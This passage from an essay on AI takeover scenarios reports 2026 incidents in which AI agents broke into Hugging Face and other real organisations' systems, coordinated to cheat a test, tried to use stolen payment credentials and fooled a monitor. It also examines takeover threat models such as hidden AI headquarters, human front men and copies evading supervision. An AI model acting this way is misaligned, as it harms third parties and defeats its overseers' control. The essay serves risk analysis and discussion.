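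No single decision stopped the agents. Their activity fell after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach). Agents then turned to OpenAI's internal network until a security alert on 19 July, when staff began to halt the tests. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the research model that had caused most of the damage. The company hadn't known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

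Eleven days passed between the first message on the agents' main message board and the alert. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 story has to stay hidden for about a week, and readers may doubt that it could. These agents managed it while leaving tens of thousands of messages on their developer's computers. One OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp its significance.

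Better supervision would probably have made a large difference. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later test, the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT made its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But OpenAI improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so it may work less well against agents that behave differently.

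The incident also suggests that copies can be useful to an AI but don't automatically cooperate. By pooling their work, the agents reached goals that METR thinks none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. But others refused to join, a few destroyed data to stop its transfer, and some got in each other's way.

### Claude models in real systems

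Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left the connection open. Each Claude model worked alone, unlike OpenAI's agents, and ran for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time.

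| Model | What it gained | What is known about why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems installed its malicious software, and it reached a security company's database | Anthropic found the incident later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Anthropic found the incident later |
| An internal research model | It entered accounts belonging to unrelated organisations | It stood down when it realised that they were real |
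| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It entered other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon the task | Anthropic found the incident later |

The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because the model continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic edited the record to make the evidence clearer and ran the model again. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. One of Anthropic's new monitors would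 have missed the original incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

Mythos 5 also had trouble paying for something it needed, a problem that Yudkowsky's stories skip over. It needed a phone number to register an email address, and tried to pay for one by using other people's payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency. It failed to get any money and found a free alternative. This suggests that an AI that can break into a security company's database may still struggle to buy a phone number, although one failed attempt is weak evidence.

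### How much of the story has happened

Some early steps of the minimal-asset stories have now happened outside fiction.

| Step in the stories | In the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Reach the internet without permission | OpenAI's agents did this |
| Break into other people's computers | OpenAI's agents and four Claude models did this |
| Get money | Mythos 5 tried and failed |
| Recruit a person | One OpenAI agent suggested emailing the owner of some data, and another objected |
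| Run copies that the developer can't shut down | Neither company reported this |
| Build machinery that works without people | Nothing of the kind happened |

Sceptics could once dismiss the first two steps by proposing to keep the AI on a sealed computer. In 2026, one company's seal failed because of a settings mistake, and another's failed because the agents found ways through it. Neither failure required a superintelligence or a gatekeeper whom the AI could persuade.

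However, these systems started with their developers' hardware, tools that people had supplied, and computing time that somebody else paid for. When a run ended, the agent's work ended too, unless it had left notes for another agent. An AI with one rented server would have had to find those resources first. The incidents therefore support the third premise much more directly than the first.

None of them was an attempted takeover. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the tasks it had set them. OpenAI's agents spent most of those eleven days trying to cheat, while an AI that wanted to keep what it had gained would presumably have spent them making itself harder to remove.

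## Stories in which the AI starts with resources

Some takeover stories begin with an AI in roughly the position of OpenAI's agents, with many copies already running on its developer's computers. They usually give the AI more assets than today's agents have, and assume it is much less capable than a superintelligence. These stories are direct arguments that a less capable AI could take over if it started with more resources, and they don't depend on any AI being able to take over from nothing.

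### Several hundred million workers

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known calculation of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asked only whether AIs would win if they attacked people, not why they would attack. He imagined AI that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, though not necessarily better.

The calculation relies on the fact that developers use far more computing power to train an AI than to run one copy of it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing power an AI would need by comparison with the human brain and other biological processes. He supposed that the AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations (single pieces of arithmetic), and that running it would take 10^14 operations per second. The computing power that went into training would then be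 enough to run the AI for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky wrote "several hundred million" and compared this with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. That was 5% to 10% of the working-age population, more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. Comparing headcounts understates the work the copies could do, since a copy that runs day and night for a year works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

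He expected the number to grow. The AIs could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one, until there were billions of them. He asked readers to imagine a population of skilled people on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thought we would be right to worry about them, even though they couldn't touch anything here.

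Because people could still switch off the servers, the AIs would need what Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run computers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They might recruit people to rent it for them, so that on paper it belonged to humans. They might secretly use a company's servers for their own work while making it look like the company's. If they already operated military drones, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. He thought a headquarters could grow until governments were as reluctant to attack it as they are to attack many small countries. AIs elsewhere would then join in, including the ones people were relying on for help.

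The steps after the calculation are much less well supported. Karnofsky called his account of the headquarters "necessarily speculative" and offered it as a set of examples. His main claim was that so many capable minds would find *some* way to protect themselves. In 2008, Yudkowsky made the same kind of claim about his laboratory order, but he relied on one extraordinary mind to find a way rather than a great many ordinary ones.

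### How the number has aged

Karnofsky's result is a ratio, so changing either of his two assumptions changes it proportionally. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate instead would have given about 30 million copies. He noted that also using her central assumptions for training would have raised the total above his own figure.

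Known training runs are still far smaller than 10^30 operations. The largest in a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. By Karnofsky's figure for the computation each copy needs, that is enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year. But the computing power used in training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate training runs would reach 10^30 operations less than five years after Grok 4.

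Karnofsky's estimate that running the AI takes 10^14 operations per second looks reasonable so far. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 produces between 100,000 and 1 million tokens (words or parts of words) to complete a software task that takes a person an hour. Each token takes an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations. Spread over the hour, this comes to between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second, which puts Karnofsky's figure near the top of the range.

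Epoch AI used similar figures to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run in 2025 on the tasks AI could already do. It estimated the model's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. If each token were equivalent to a token of human thought, that would equal 80 million people working eight-hour days. A second estimate, based on software tasks, was lower, at between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 400,000 and 300 million.

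In a 2022 appendix to *Set Sail For Fail?*, Ricón objected to Karnofsky's method because it counts arithmetic operations and ignores memory. OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-3 on 1,024 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each. The model takes up 350 gigabytes, so only about 90 copies would fit on those chips. Counting operations alone would give something like 100,000 copies, each producing one token a second.

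He was right that memory matters, but 90 is too low a count of workers. Each worker doesn't need its own copy of the model, because a server can load it once and use it for many tasks at the same time. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used the supply of memory to estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones.

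| Estimate | Hardware it counts | AIs at work at once |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | What it takes to train the first human-level AI | About 300 million |
| Karnofsky's method applied to Grok 4 | What it took to train Grok 4 | About 160,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | What OpenAI uses to run its models | About 7 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | AI chips made worldwide through 2027 | 33 to 171 million |

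The bottom row covers the whole world's supply, and no single developer has most of it. Epoch AI's research list, *Economic impact of AI*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But a developer has more hardware than its largest training run uses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that final training runs take up a minority of the computing power companies use for research.

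These numbers go out of date quickly. Since 2023, the cost of getting a given level of performance from AI has fallen about 13-fold a year, by Epoch AI's measure. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. So Karnofsky's total no longer looks outlandish for the world as a whole, although a single developer would probably start with far fewer copies than he supposed.

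How much this matters depends on what the copies are used for. *Counting AGIs*, a discussion of several such estimates, puts the number of people behind recent progress in AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. Even 160,000 human-level AIs would be a large addition to that workforce. But they would be a tiny minority in a world of 5 billion workers, and Karnofsky's main argument was that AIs would rival humanity in numbers. If the initial population is small, that argument depends on the AIs' ability to multiply.

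### Fewer premises or fewer assets

Ricón agreed with Karnofsky's conclusion but thought the number of AIs was irrelevant. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, he asked how dangerous an AI would still be without the three abilities that many readers find hardest to believe in. His AI can't build nanotechnology beyond what biology already does, improve itself much, or persuade people better than the best human con artist could. But it thinks fast, remembers everything and plans better than people. He also assumed that its makers had given it a hostile goal and no safeguards, so he could focus on whether it would win.

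He pictured Google with all its employees linked by telepathy, able to remember as much as they liked and thinking 100 times faster than normal. The company would have no meetings, office politics or leaks to the press. He thought it could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time, and that the same argument applied even more strongly to more advanced AIs.

In one of his examples, the AI uses a stolen identity to set up a company online. It hires a chief of staff who never meets the founder, supposedly a reclusive engineer with an inheritance, and adds invented colleagues to the company's chat system so that the real employees don't wonder how so few people get so much done. The company develops robots until its factories can run themselves. Ricón noted that without nanotechnology, the AI needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots, and he wasn't sure anyone could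 develop such robots without trial and error and experts on site.

Ricón's rule was to use only the premises that a conclusion needs, which often conflicts with giving the AI as few assets as possible. Because Yudkowsky's AI starts without robots or factories, readers have to believe that molecular machinery is possible. Someone who gives this a 20% chance can't put the chance of that pathway above 20%, however intelligent the AI is. Ricón's argument doesn't have this limit because it doesn't require nanotechnology, though his AI would be more dangerous if nanotechnology were possible.

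Giving an AI assets also adds premises that readers must accept, such as the existence of ten million armed robots. The rule favours assets that people already expect AIs to have, such as the one or two data centres that Ricón's AI begins with. His argument is still a fortiori, but it ranks AIs by their abilities instead of their assets.

### Handing over control

In other stories, people give up much of their power themselves. Paul Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) begins with AIs at work throughout companies and governments. In its first half, people train AIs to improve things they can measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, because they don't know how to train them to pursue what people want. The measurements keep improving but people's lives don't, and the systems gradually become too complicated for anyone to fix. This happens without anyone plotting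 it. In the second half, some AIs have learned to seek influence, and they behave well as long as that helps them get it. Then a war, a natural disaster or some other shock makes many of them fail at once, and people have too little control left to recover.

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI sets out to take over. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AIs can fill most of these roles, institutions have less reason to pay attention to what people want. Each replacement may make sense to whoever decides on it, and anyone who holds back risks losing to a competitor. Eventually people may be unable to change course.

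Events move much faster in *AI 2027*. It opens with AI agents that take instructions over a chat program, as employees do, and often bungle the work. The accompanying *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. In the scenario's bad ending, the company finds signs that its best AI is working against it, but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. That AI designs a successor loyal to it, and people give the successor factories and robots. Since these AIs have both vast resources and superhuman ability, the scenario can't show that resources would be enough for a less capable AI to take over.

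*AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a loss-of-control scenario in which a company's new AI speeds up its research tenfold. Tests suggest that the AI will soon be able to deceive the people who supervise it, but here too, fear of a competitor leads the company to use it anyway. The AI earns the staff's trust with useful discoveries, then helps its allies argue that colleagues who want stronger safety measures shouldn't have power. Some employees are worried enough to warn the government, but don't know whom to call.

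Yudkowsky and Soares describe three alternative openings on a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one, AI spreads through the economy until the AIs could cut humanity out. The other two begin with a sudden breakthrough, one in how AIs learn and remember, the other after progress has stalled for years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to win in all three, but the gradual version needs many AIs to act together. If a breakthrough put a single system far enough ahead, it might be able to act alone.

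| Story | Starting assets | Capability | AIs that must cooperate | What people must do | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-asset story | A computer and an internet connection | Far above human | One | Fill an order and run an errand | A week or so, if anyone notices |
| Karnofsky, many AIs | Up to hundreds of millions of copies | About human | A large share of them | Deploy AI widely | Unstated, with some warning signs |
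| *Set Sail For Fail?* | One or two data centres | Human or better, but much faster | One, or a group acting as one | Run it without safeguards | As long as it takes to build robots |
| "What Failure Looks Like" | Jobs throughout companies and governments | Enough to run much of society | None in the first half, many in the second | Rely on systems they can't correct | Years |
| *AI 2027* | A leading company's computers, later factories and robots | Rises to far above human | Copies of the leading AI, later its rivals too | Carry on after a warning | A few years |
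| "Gradual Disempowerment" | A growing share of human roles | Enough to replace most workers | None | Keep replacing one another | Years or decades |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's gradual version | A growing share of the economy | Enough to run it without people | Many | Patch each problem and carry on | Years, then perhaps none |

As the last column shows, people have years to respond instead of a week. The extra time helps them less than it might, because in most of these stories they would spend those years earning money from the AIs. Karnofsky expected warning signs but doubted that people would act on them in time. He compared the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

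### What a large workforce can't hurry

Adding researchers doesn't always increase discoveries at the same rate. Scientists now publish many times more papers a year than in the mid-20th century, but it isn't clear that science advances many times faster. One reason is the need for experiments, which titotal expected to slow down nanotechnology too. An AI can learn the board game Go in days by playing against itself, because the rules are fixed and the computer can immediately determine who won, but it can't learn chemistry that way.

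Weapons and factories also take a long time to build. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from its first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Cleverer engineers would have saved some of that time, but not the time it takes to forge parts, test them and train crews. An AI that planned to arm its headquarters would have to keep it safe during those years, while governments could freeze its bank accounts and cut off its supplies. If the AI relied on a human front man, it would also have to keep him loyal without meeting him.

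Dividing up the work is another problem. A company that gained a million remote workers overnight would struggle to find useful work for them all. It could send robots down a mine or drones over a city fairly easily, but a million analysts would mostly repeat one another's work. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers may make limited progress, depending on how well they can split up a problem and combine the results. AI managers might organise the other AIs, but people would then know less about what their company was doing, which would make it easier for AIs to hide things from them.

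These objections are strongest against Karnofsky's headquarters and Ricón's robot company, where the AIs have to build up their own strength and hide its purpose. They are weaker where people want the factories built. A ten-year project is a serious risk for an AI that has to stay hidden throughout, but a government that is paying for the project will protect it. In "Gradual Disempowerment", slow progress hardly helps people unless they use the time to change direction.

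Karnofsky's AI might be so expensive that governments would be involved from the start. At a 2021 price of about a dollar for 10^17 operations, training it would have cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing is cheaper now, but a government might still pay for the project and put it in a guarded site with its own power supply, especially if it feared falling behind a rival. The AIs would then have something very like a headquarters without having to recruit anyone, but they would also have armed guards, close supervision and a rival with a reason to sabotage them.

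### Keeping the copies together

Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would coordinate. He didn't explain how, except to remark in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. That explains how they could exchange messages, but not why every copy that received one would join in.

With so many copies, even rare disloyalty could ruin a plot. If a million AIs know about it and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of telling a human, the chance that none of them tells is 37%. With ten million AIs, it falls to about 1 in 20,000.

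However, the chances probably aren't independent. Copies of one model have the same training, so if one would keep the secret, most of the others probably would too. The plotters could also tell only a few copies. But copies can still make different decisions, because each has a different task and has seen different things. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. AIs from different companies would have less in common, and a plot that covered the whole economy would probably need AIs from more than one company.

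Karnofsky considered the objection that AIs owned by different companies and governments would hold one another in check. He replied that if the AIs share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to work together, only their total strength relative to that of humans matters. This is true, but it assumes that the AIs would cooperate, which is the point in dispute.

His story therefore needs people to deploy AI widely, the AIs to work together, and supervision to fail. A reader who gives each a 60% chance and treats them as independent would put the chance of all three at 22%. The three may well be correlated, since competition between companies can speed up deployment and weaken supervision at the same time. Still, someone who is confident that a superintelligence is coming but doubts that millions of lesser AIs would ever cooperate could reasonably find Yudkowsky's story more likely.

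That wouldn't contradict monotonicity, which concerns an AI's overall chance of winning and not the chance that one particular story about it comes true.

### If people keep the AIs few

Since these stories depend heavily on what people give to AIs, an obvious response is to give AIs less. Karnofsky considered a world that restricts human-level AI to a tiny part of its computing power, and thought it might in many ways be *more* dangerous. He quoted Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money. The allies would rent more servers, and the operation might look like an investment firm to an outsider. The AI would also have few competitors for the computers.

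This AI starts with almost as little as Yudkowsky's, but it needs only human-level ability, because it can copy itself onto the world's many computers. *Set Sail For Fail?* gives a reason to think people could stop it. A very capable AI would probably be too large for home computers, so it would have to run in big data centres, and a handful of companies own most of those. If those companies kept intruders out, the AI would have few places to run.

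Shulman, who reviewed the essay, thought Ricón underestimated how well an AI could run across many scattered machines. He added that data centres contain a lot of computing power that an intruder could use without the owners noticing. Another reviewer pointed to a simulation in which training a large model over the internet was only 1.3 to 3.5 times slower than usual, even with the chips spread over eight cities on three continents. Ricón accepted the result but noted that those were powerful specialised chips, which are likely to be better guarded than most home computers.

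## How the story affects belief in the risk

People tell takeover stories partly to convince others that AI is dangerous, but a valid argument can fail to convince. Suppose a reader gives an AI a 5% chance of taking over if it starts with nothing and a 30% chance if it starts with a company's resources. If more resources never hurt, the second estimate must be at least as high as the first. It already is, so the a fortiori argument gives this reader no reason to change their mind.

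Another reader might start by giving the AI on a single computer a 40% chance of winning and the AI with a data centre a 10% chance. Those figures conflict, so the reader has to change at least one, but the argument doesn't determine which. They could raise the 10% to 40%, or they could decide that the AI with a data centre really would lose and that the story had led them to overestimate the AI on a single computer. The argument therefore increases belief in the risk only among readers who find its premise more credible than its conclusion and still trust the premise after comparing the two. Few people are likely to start out that way, since an AI with a data centre sounds more dangerous than one without.

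The story can do more than the argument because it can change how likely the premise seems. Someone who gives an AI a 2% chance of winning, with or without starting resources, may never have considered that a program could order molecules by email and pay a stranger to mix them. If hearing this raises their estimate for an AI without resources to 15%, their estimate for one with resources must rise to at least 15% too. But a reader who doesn't find the steps believable may end up less worried than before.

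### How the story can backfire

The story can backfire in three ways. Readers can mistake it for a forecast when it is meant as a lower bound, reject its conclusion because they reject the example, or lose trust in whoever told it.

Yudkowsky describes an AI with one computer to show how little it would need. Someone who takes this as a forecast will look for the danger in the wrong place. They may feel safe once laboratories start checking their customers' identities, and see no reason to worry about an AI that a company is already running on 200,000 GPUs. They may also expect a fairly even fight, because the AI in the story has so little.

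Readers who dismiss the risk because they reject the story are making a logical mistake, since an AI that couldn't win from nothing might still win if it started with resources. The mistake is easy to make when the story describes the only route to takeover they have heard of. Refuting the story should lower their estimate of the risk somewhat, but not to zero.

Losing trust in the storyteller needn't be a mistake at all. Suppose a chemist thinks there is an even chance that a certain writer on AI is careful with evidence. She guesses that one careful writer in ten would say that an AI could build molecular machines within weeks, and that four careless writers in ten would. After she reads this claim, the chance that the writer is careful falls to

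(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 20%

She now has a reason to discount the writer's other claims, including those about how companies train AI, which she can't check and which have nothing to do with chemistry. Experts are especially likely to react this way because they can judge one step of the story for themselves.

### Nanotechnology and lost credibility

A materials scientist who uses the name leplen described this problem in a 2013 forum post called *For FAI*. leplen fully accepted that an AI more intelligent than people could take control of the Earth, and expected it to do so by manipulating people, rigging elections and planning better than its opponents. But leplen objected to molecular nanotechnology as less likely than superhuman AI and unnecessary to the argument. The post compares building it to making Lego structures by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded.

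The post is mostly about how such claims affect an audience. leplen felt nervous about showing writing on Friendly AI to colleagues. Other essays on the same site had earned leplen's goodwill before the nanobots came up. Without that goodwill, leplen would have dismissed the whole movement as soft science fiction and been very hard to win back. This is only one person's guess, but leplen agreed with the conclusion and had no wish to discredit it.

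Some people who replied agreed, including one who had always read Yudkowsky's pathway as a placeholder for any powerful new technology, with nanotechnology as one example among a dozen. Much of the discussion then moved on to whether bacteria mark the limit of what tiny machines can do, whether nanomachines could take a planet apart, and how badly Drexler's 1980s forecasts had turned out. These are interesting questions, but a reader could follow the whole exchange and learn very little about AI.

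The following year, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked for takeover routes that relied less on nanotechnology. It argued that these would help people prepare, and that "concrete, plausible pictures of doom" would probably motivate people more than abstract arguments. Several commenters distrusted the second reason. One called the post "a request for scary stories" and wanted several pages on the available technology, the AI's hardware and its motives before anyone wrote a plot. Another asked whether MIRI was collecting material for a "Dark Arts exercise". "Dark Arts" is the forum's term for persuading people by exploiting weaknesses in how they think.

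Others defended the request. One argued that casual readers find a takeover hard to picture because so much about it is unknown, so an example can supply the missing details for now and a more rigorous version can follow. Another pointed out that governments often ask experts to imagine disasters in order to prevent them. A critic replied that such exercises begin with a long list of assumptions, which the request didn't have.

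The suggestions also showed how hard it is to find a takeover route that nobody calls magic. One commenter proposed allowing the AI any skill that a human had ever had, used without mistakes and on many tasks at once, but no discoveries in new physics. Such an AI could do freelance work online, rent computers with the money and recruit helpers. The commenter thought people could do every step, but admitted that a worldwide secret society of devoted followers sounded like nanotechnology in another form.

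Another critic estimated that even if an AI captured all the profits from high-speed share trading, it would make only one or two billion dollars a year, or 0.001% to 0.002% of the world's output. The same critic found it ludicrous that Yudkowsky's story gave more evidence that an AI could find a laboratory to make DNA than that it could solve protein folding.

That was a fair complaint about the evidence, but six years later AlphaFold 2 went a long way towards solving the problem. So a writer can lose an expert's trust over a claim that later turns out to be largely right. The expert's reaction shows only that the example was a poor way to persuade that expert.

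### Readers who doubt that any AI would go rogue

Leaving out nanotechnology won't persuade every sceptic. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people dismiss existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something close to it) because they are used to technology that people ultimately control and find it implausible that a superintelligence would escape that control. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is otherwise sympathetic to concerns about existential risk but reacts with irritation to the "paperclip" story, in which an AI destroys humanity in pursuit of the trivial goal of making paperclips.

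Nielsen thinks these sceptics are mistaken, because the underlying danger is the power a superintelligence would provide, whoever uses it. A doomsday cult could ask a perfectly obedient superintelligence to design a virus, so even people who reject every story about rogue AI would still have to worry.

Nielsen's complaint is broader than leplen's. leplen's colleagues might accept a story in which the AI uses money and hired help instead of nanobots. The people Nielsen describes would reject that story too, because they don't believe the AI would turn against its owners. They would also reject one in which it starts with a company's data centres, even though the extra resources make its victory easier to believe.

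Nielsen's own way of presenting the danger also relies on a difficult premise, that some cheap and easily made technology could end humanity and that AI would help people find it. He mentions a detailed exchange with an acquaintance he respects enormously, who thought this extremely unlikely. A new example may therefore win over some doubters and put off others. Nielsen draws on conversations and public arguments, so he can't say how many people would fall into each group.

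### What experiments have found about detail

Detail can also make a story *more* convincing than it should be. Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment from 1981 on what President Reagan would do in office. It found that 68% of the subjects thought he was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. That can't be right, because for any two events

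P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper, they reported a test on 115 professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%.

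The forecasters can be partly excused, because the question about Poland may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first group had overlooked. If so, the second group's higher estimate was reasonable, and the first group erred by not thinking of that cause. A takeover story can legitimately raise a reader's estimate in the same way, by showing them a route they hadn't thought of. This doesn't excuse the answers to the question about Reagan, because those subjects saw both statements and ranked them against each other.

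In contrast, leplen found that a detail made the story *less* believable, perhaps because it was a different kind of detail. An invasion of Poland was a familiar fear in the early 1980s, and it explained why the two countries might break off relations. Molecular nanotechnology explains how an AI could get physical power, but it gives readers who don't think the technology is possible another reason to doubt the story. Neither experiment tested a detail that the subjects considered absurd, and neither involved AI.

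### A poll on takeover without new technology

In 2023, a blogger who finds an AI takeover easy to believe used Twitter polls to find out what other people doubted about it. The polls described a superintelligence loose on the internet with just enough resources to get more. It was much faster and smarter than people, could copy itself and wanted to kill everyone, but it couldn't improve its own intelligence or invent fundamentally new technology, such as nanotechnology.

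The AI followed a ten-step plan. It would make money, pay people to do things, stop rival superintelligences from existing, gather power, take control, automate the world's infrastructure and finally kill everyone. People estimated how likely each step was to work if the earlier steps had worked.

Most respondents accepted that the AI could make money and hire people. They were split over whether it could stop rivals, with 43.7% thinking it probably would and 48.6% thinking it probably wouldn't. When asked about the whole plan, 34.1% thought the AI would probably succeed, 49.1% thought it wouldn't, and the rest only wanted to see the results. About a third doubted that it would manage to kill everyone even after it had taken control of the world and no longer needed people.

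This AI starts with about as little as the one in Yudkowsky's stories, but people didn't have to believe in nanobots. About half of them still expected the AI to lose. Their most common doubt was about rival AIs, and giving one AI more money wouldn't settle it, because the answer depends on how many superintelligences there are and whose side they take.

The polls support only limited conclusions. Respondents were mostly the blogger's own readers, and they chose to take part. Some evidently ignored the instruction to assume that the earlier steps had worked. The blogger also couldn't link one person's answers across the questions. No second group saw a version in which the AI had nanotechnology or started with more, so there is no way to tell whether leaving these out made the takeover more or less convincing.

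The blogger also came to doubt the approach. The polls restricted the AI to ordinary methods, which may have encouraged people to imagine a film in which humanity narrowly wins. This is the same problem as mistaking a lower bound for a forecast, and each further restriction makes it worse.

There are a few anecdotes about alternatives to the nanotechnology story. One person in an online discussion about how to explain the danger had tried a story in which an AI releases a disease and controls the only medicine that suppresses it. A small group of survivors must maintain the AI's hardware in return for doses. This story seemed more convincing and less like science fiction than nanotechnology, but fewer than ten people had heard it. A defender of the nanotechnology story worried that talk of pandemics would make people think about defeating the disease and hunting down the AI's hiding place,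 as the heroes of a film would.

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of an AI's starting assets. A good one would randomly assign similar readers to versions of the same story that differed only in what the AI had at the beginning. Readers would then say how likely they thought the takeover was, how worried they were about AI in general, and how much they trusted the writer. The last two answers matter because a story could seem unlikely without weakening the wider case for AI risk.

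### What reviewers made of Sable

Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts in a company with a huge number of GPUs. Reviews of the book therefore give some idea of what readers object to when the AI starts with plenty of resources.

The book sold well at first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reported that it reached number eight in Apple's non-fiction chart and was rated 4.8 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. But people who buy and rate a book with that title are a poor guide to whether it changes sceptics' minds. The longer reviews are more useful because they explain which parts the reviewer believed.

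Some reviewers accepted the takeover story. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, by someone who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, calls it "solid". The review's only quibble is that Galvanic suddenly runs Sable on far more chips in parallel, when a real company would probably have increased the number in stages. The reviewer still rejects the book's thesis that everyone will die, arguing that the world could change a great deal before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that people could use that time to reduce the risk.

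The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* also agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but didn't need the story of Sable to be convinced. The reviewer, a parent, compares people's plans for containing a superintelligence to young children's plans for deceiving adults. A five-year-old with superglue on their hands doesn't realise how much an adult can work out from the puddle on the floor and the glue missing from the garage. The comparison explains very well why it is hard to outwit someone who knows far more. It is less helpful for explaining how an AI could win starting from nothing, because parents also own the house, hold the keys and pay for the food.

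#### Sudden gains in ability

The most detailed objections were about how quickly Sable becomes dangerous. The Argument said the weakest part of the book's case was the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. This was also Collier's main complaint in *More Was Possible*, a hostile review in Asterisk. She takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, but thinks the book depends on AI progressing very rapidly from below human ability to far above it. She counted only two sentences in the introduction on why this would happen. If progress is more gradual, people can learn from weaker AIs' failures before they face one that could take over.

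Collier also rejected the view that a book with some wrong details is still welcome if it draws attention to the danger. Different takeover stories support different policies. Studying today's models could be very valuable if many AIs slowly become more capable, but it may seem nearly useless if the threat is a single AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about an AI that can't improve itself much until well after humanity has lost power, so that their argument wouldn't depend on runaway self-improvement. He also denied that gradual progress gives people more than one chance. If astronomers discovered an asteroid heading for Earth, engineers would have learned a lot from earlier space missions but might still get only one attempt to deflect it. Studying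 an AI that tries to take over and fails is useful, but it doesn't give anyone experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

In the comments, Collier conceded that her wording about self-improvement had been inaccurate, but she kept a narrower objection that Sable wakes up one night with the ability and desire to escape, then takes over within months. Another commenter replied that she had exaggerated the jump. In the book, AI models had been having similar thoughts for years, and Sable is just the first one clever enough to act on them. Sable's three technical advances are no more surprising than those between real generations of models. A third person noted that Sable still develops, in a single night, a way of thinking that defeats the company's monitoring, so a corrected version of Collier's objection still holds.

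Harms is right that Sable doesn't need to become a superintelligence before it escapes, but his reply still requires a capability threshold below which the company's precautions work and above which they fail. Collier argued that no particular level of intelligence is enough for world domination, because success also depends on the AI's resources and how people respond. The biologists she consulted doubted that the AI could develop the book's biotechnology without many slow experiments. Setting the threshold for given starting assets accounts for the AI's resources, but a story can't show where that threshold lies.

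#### Careless people and bad prose

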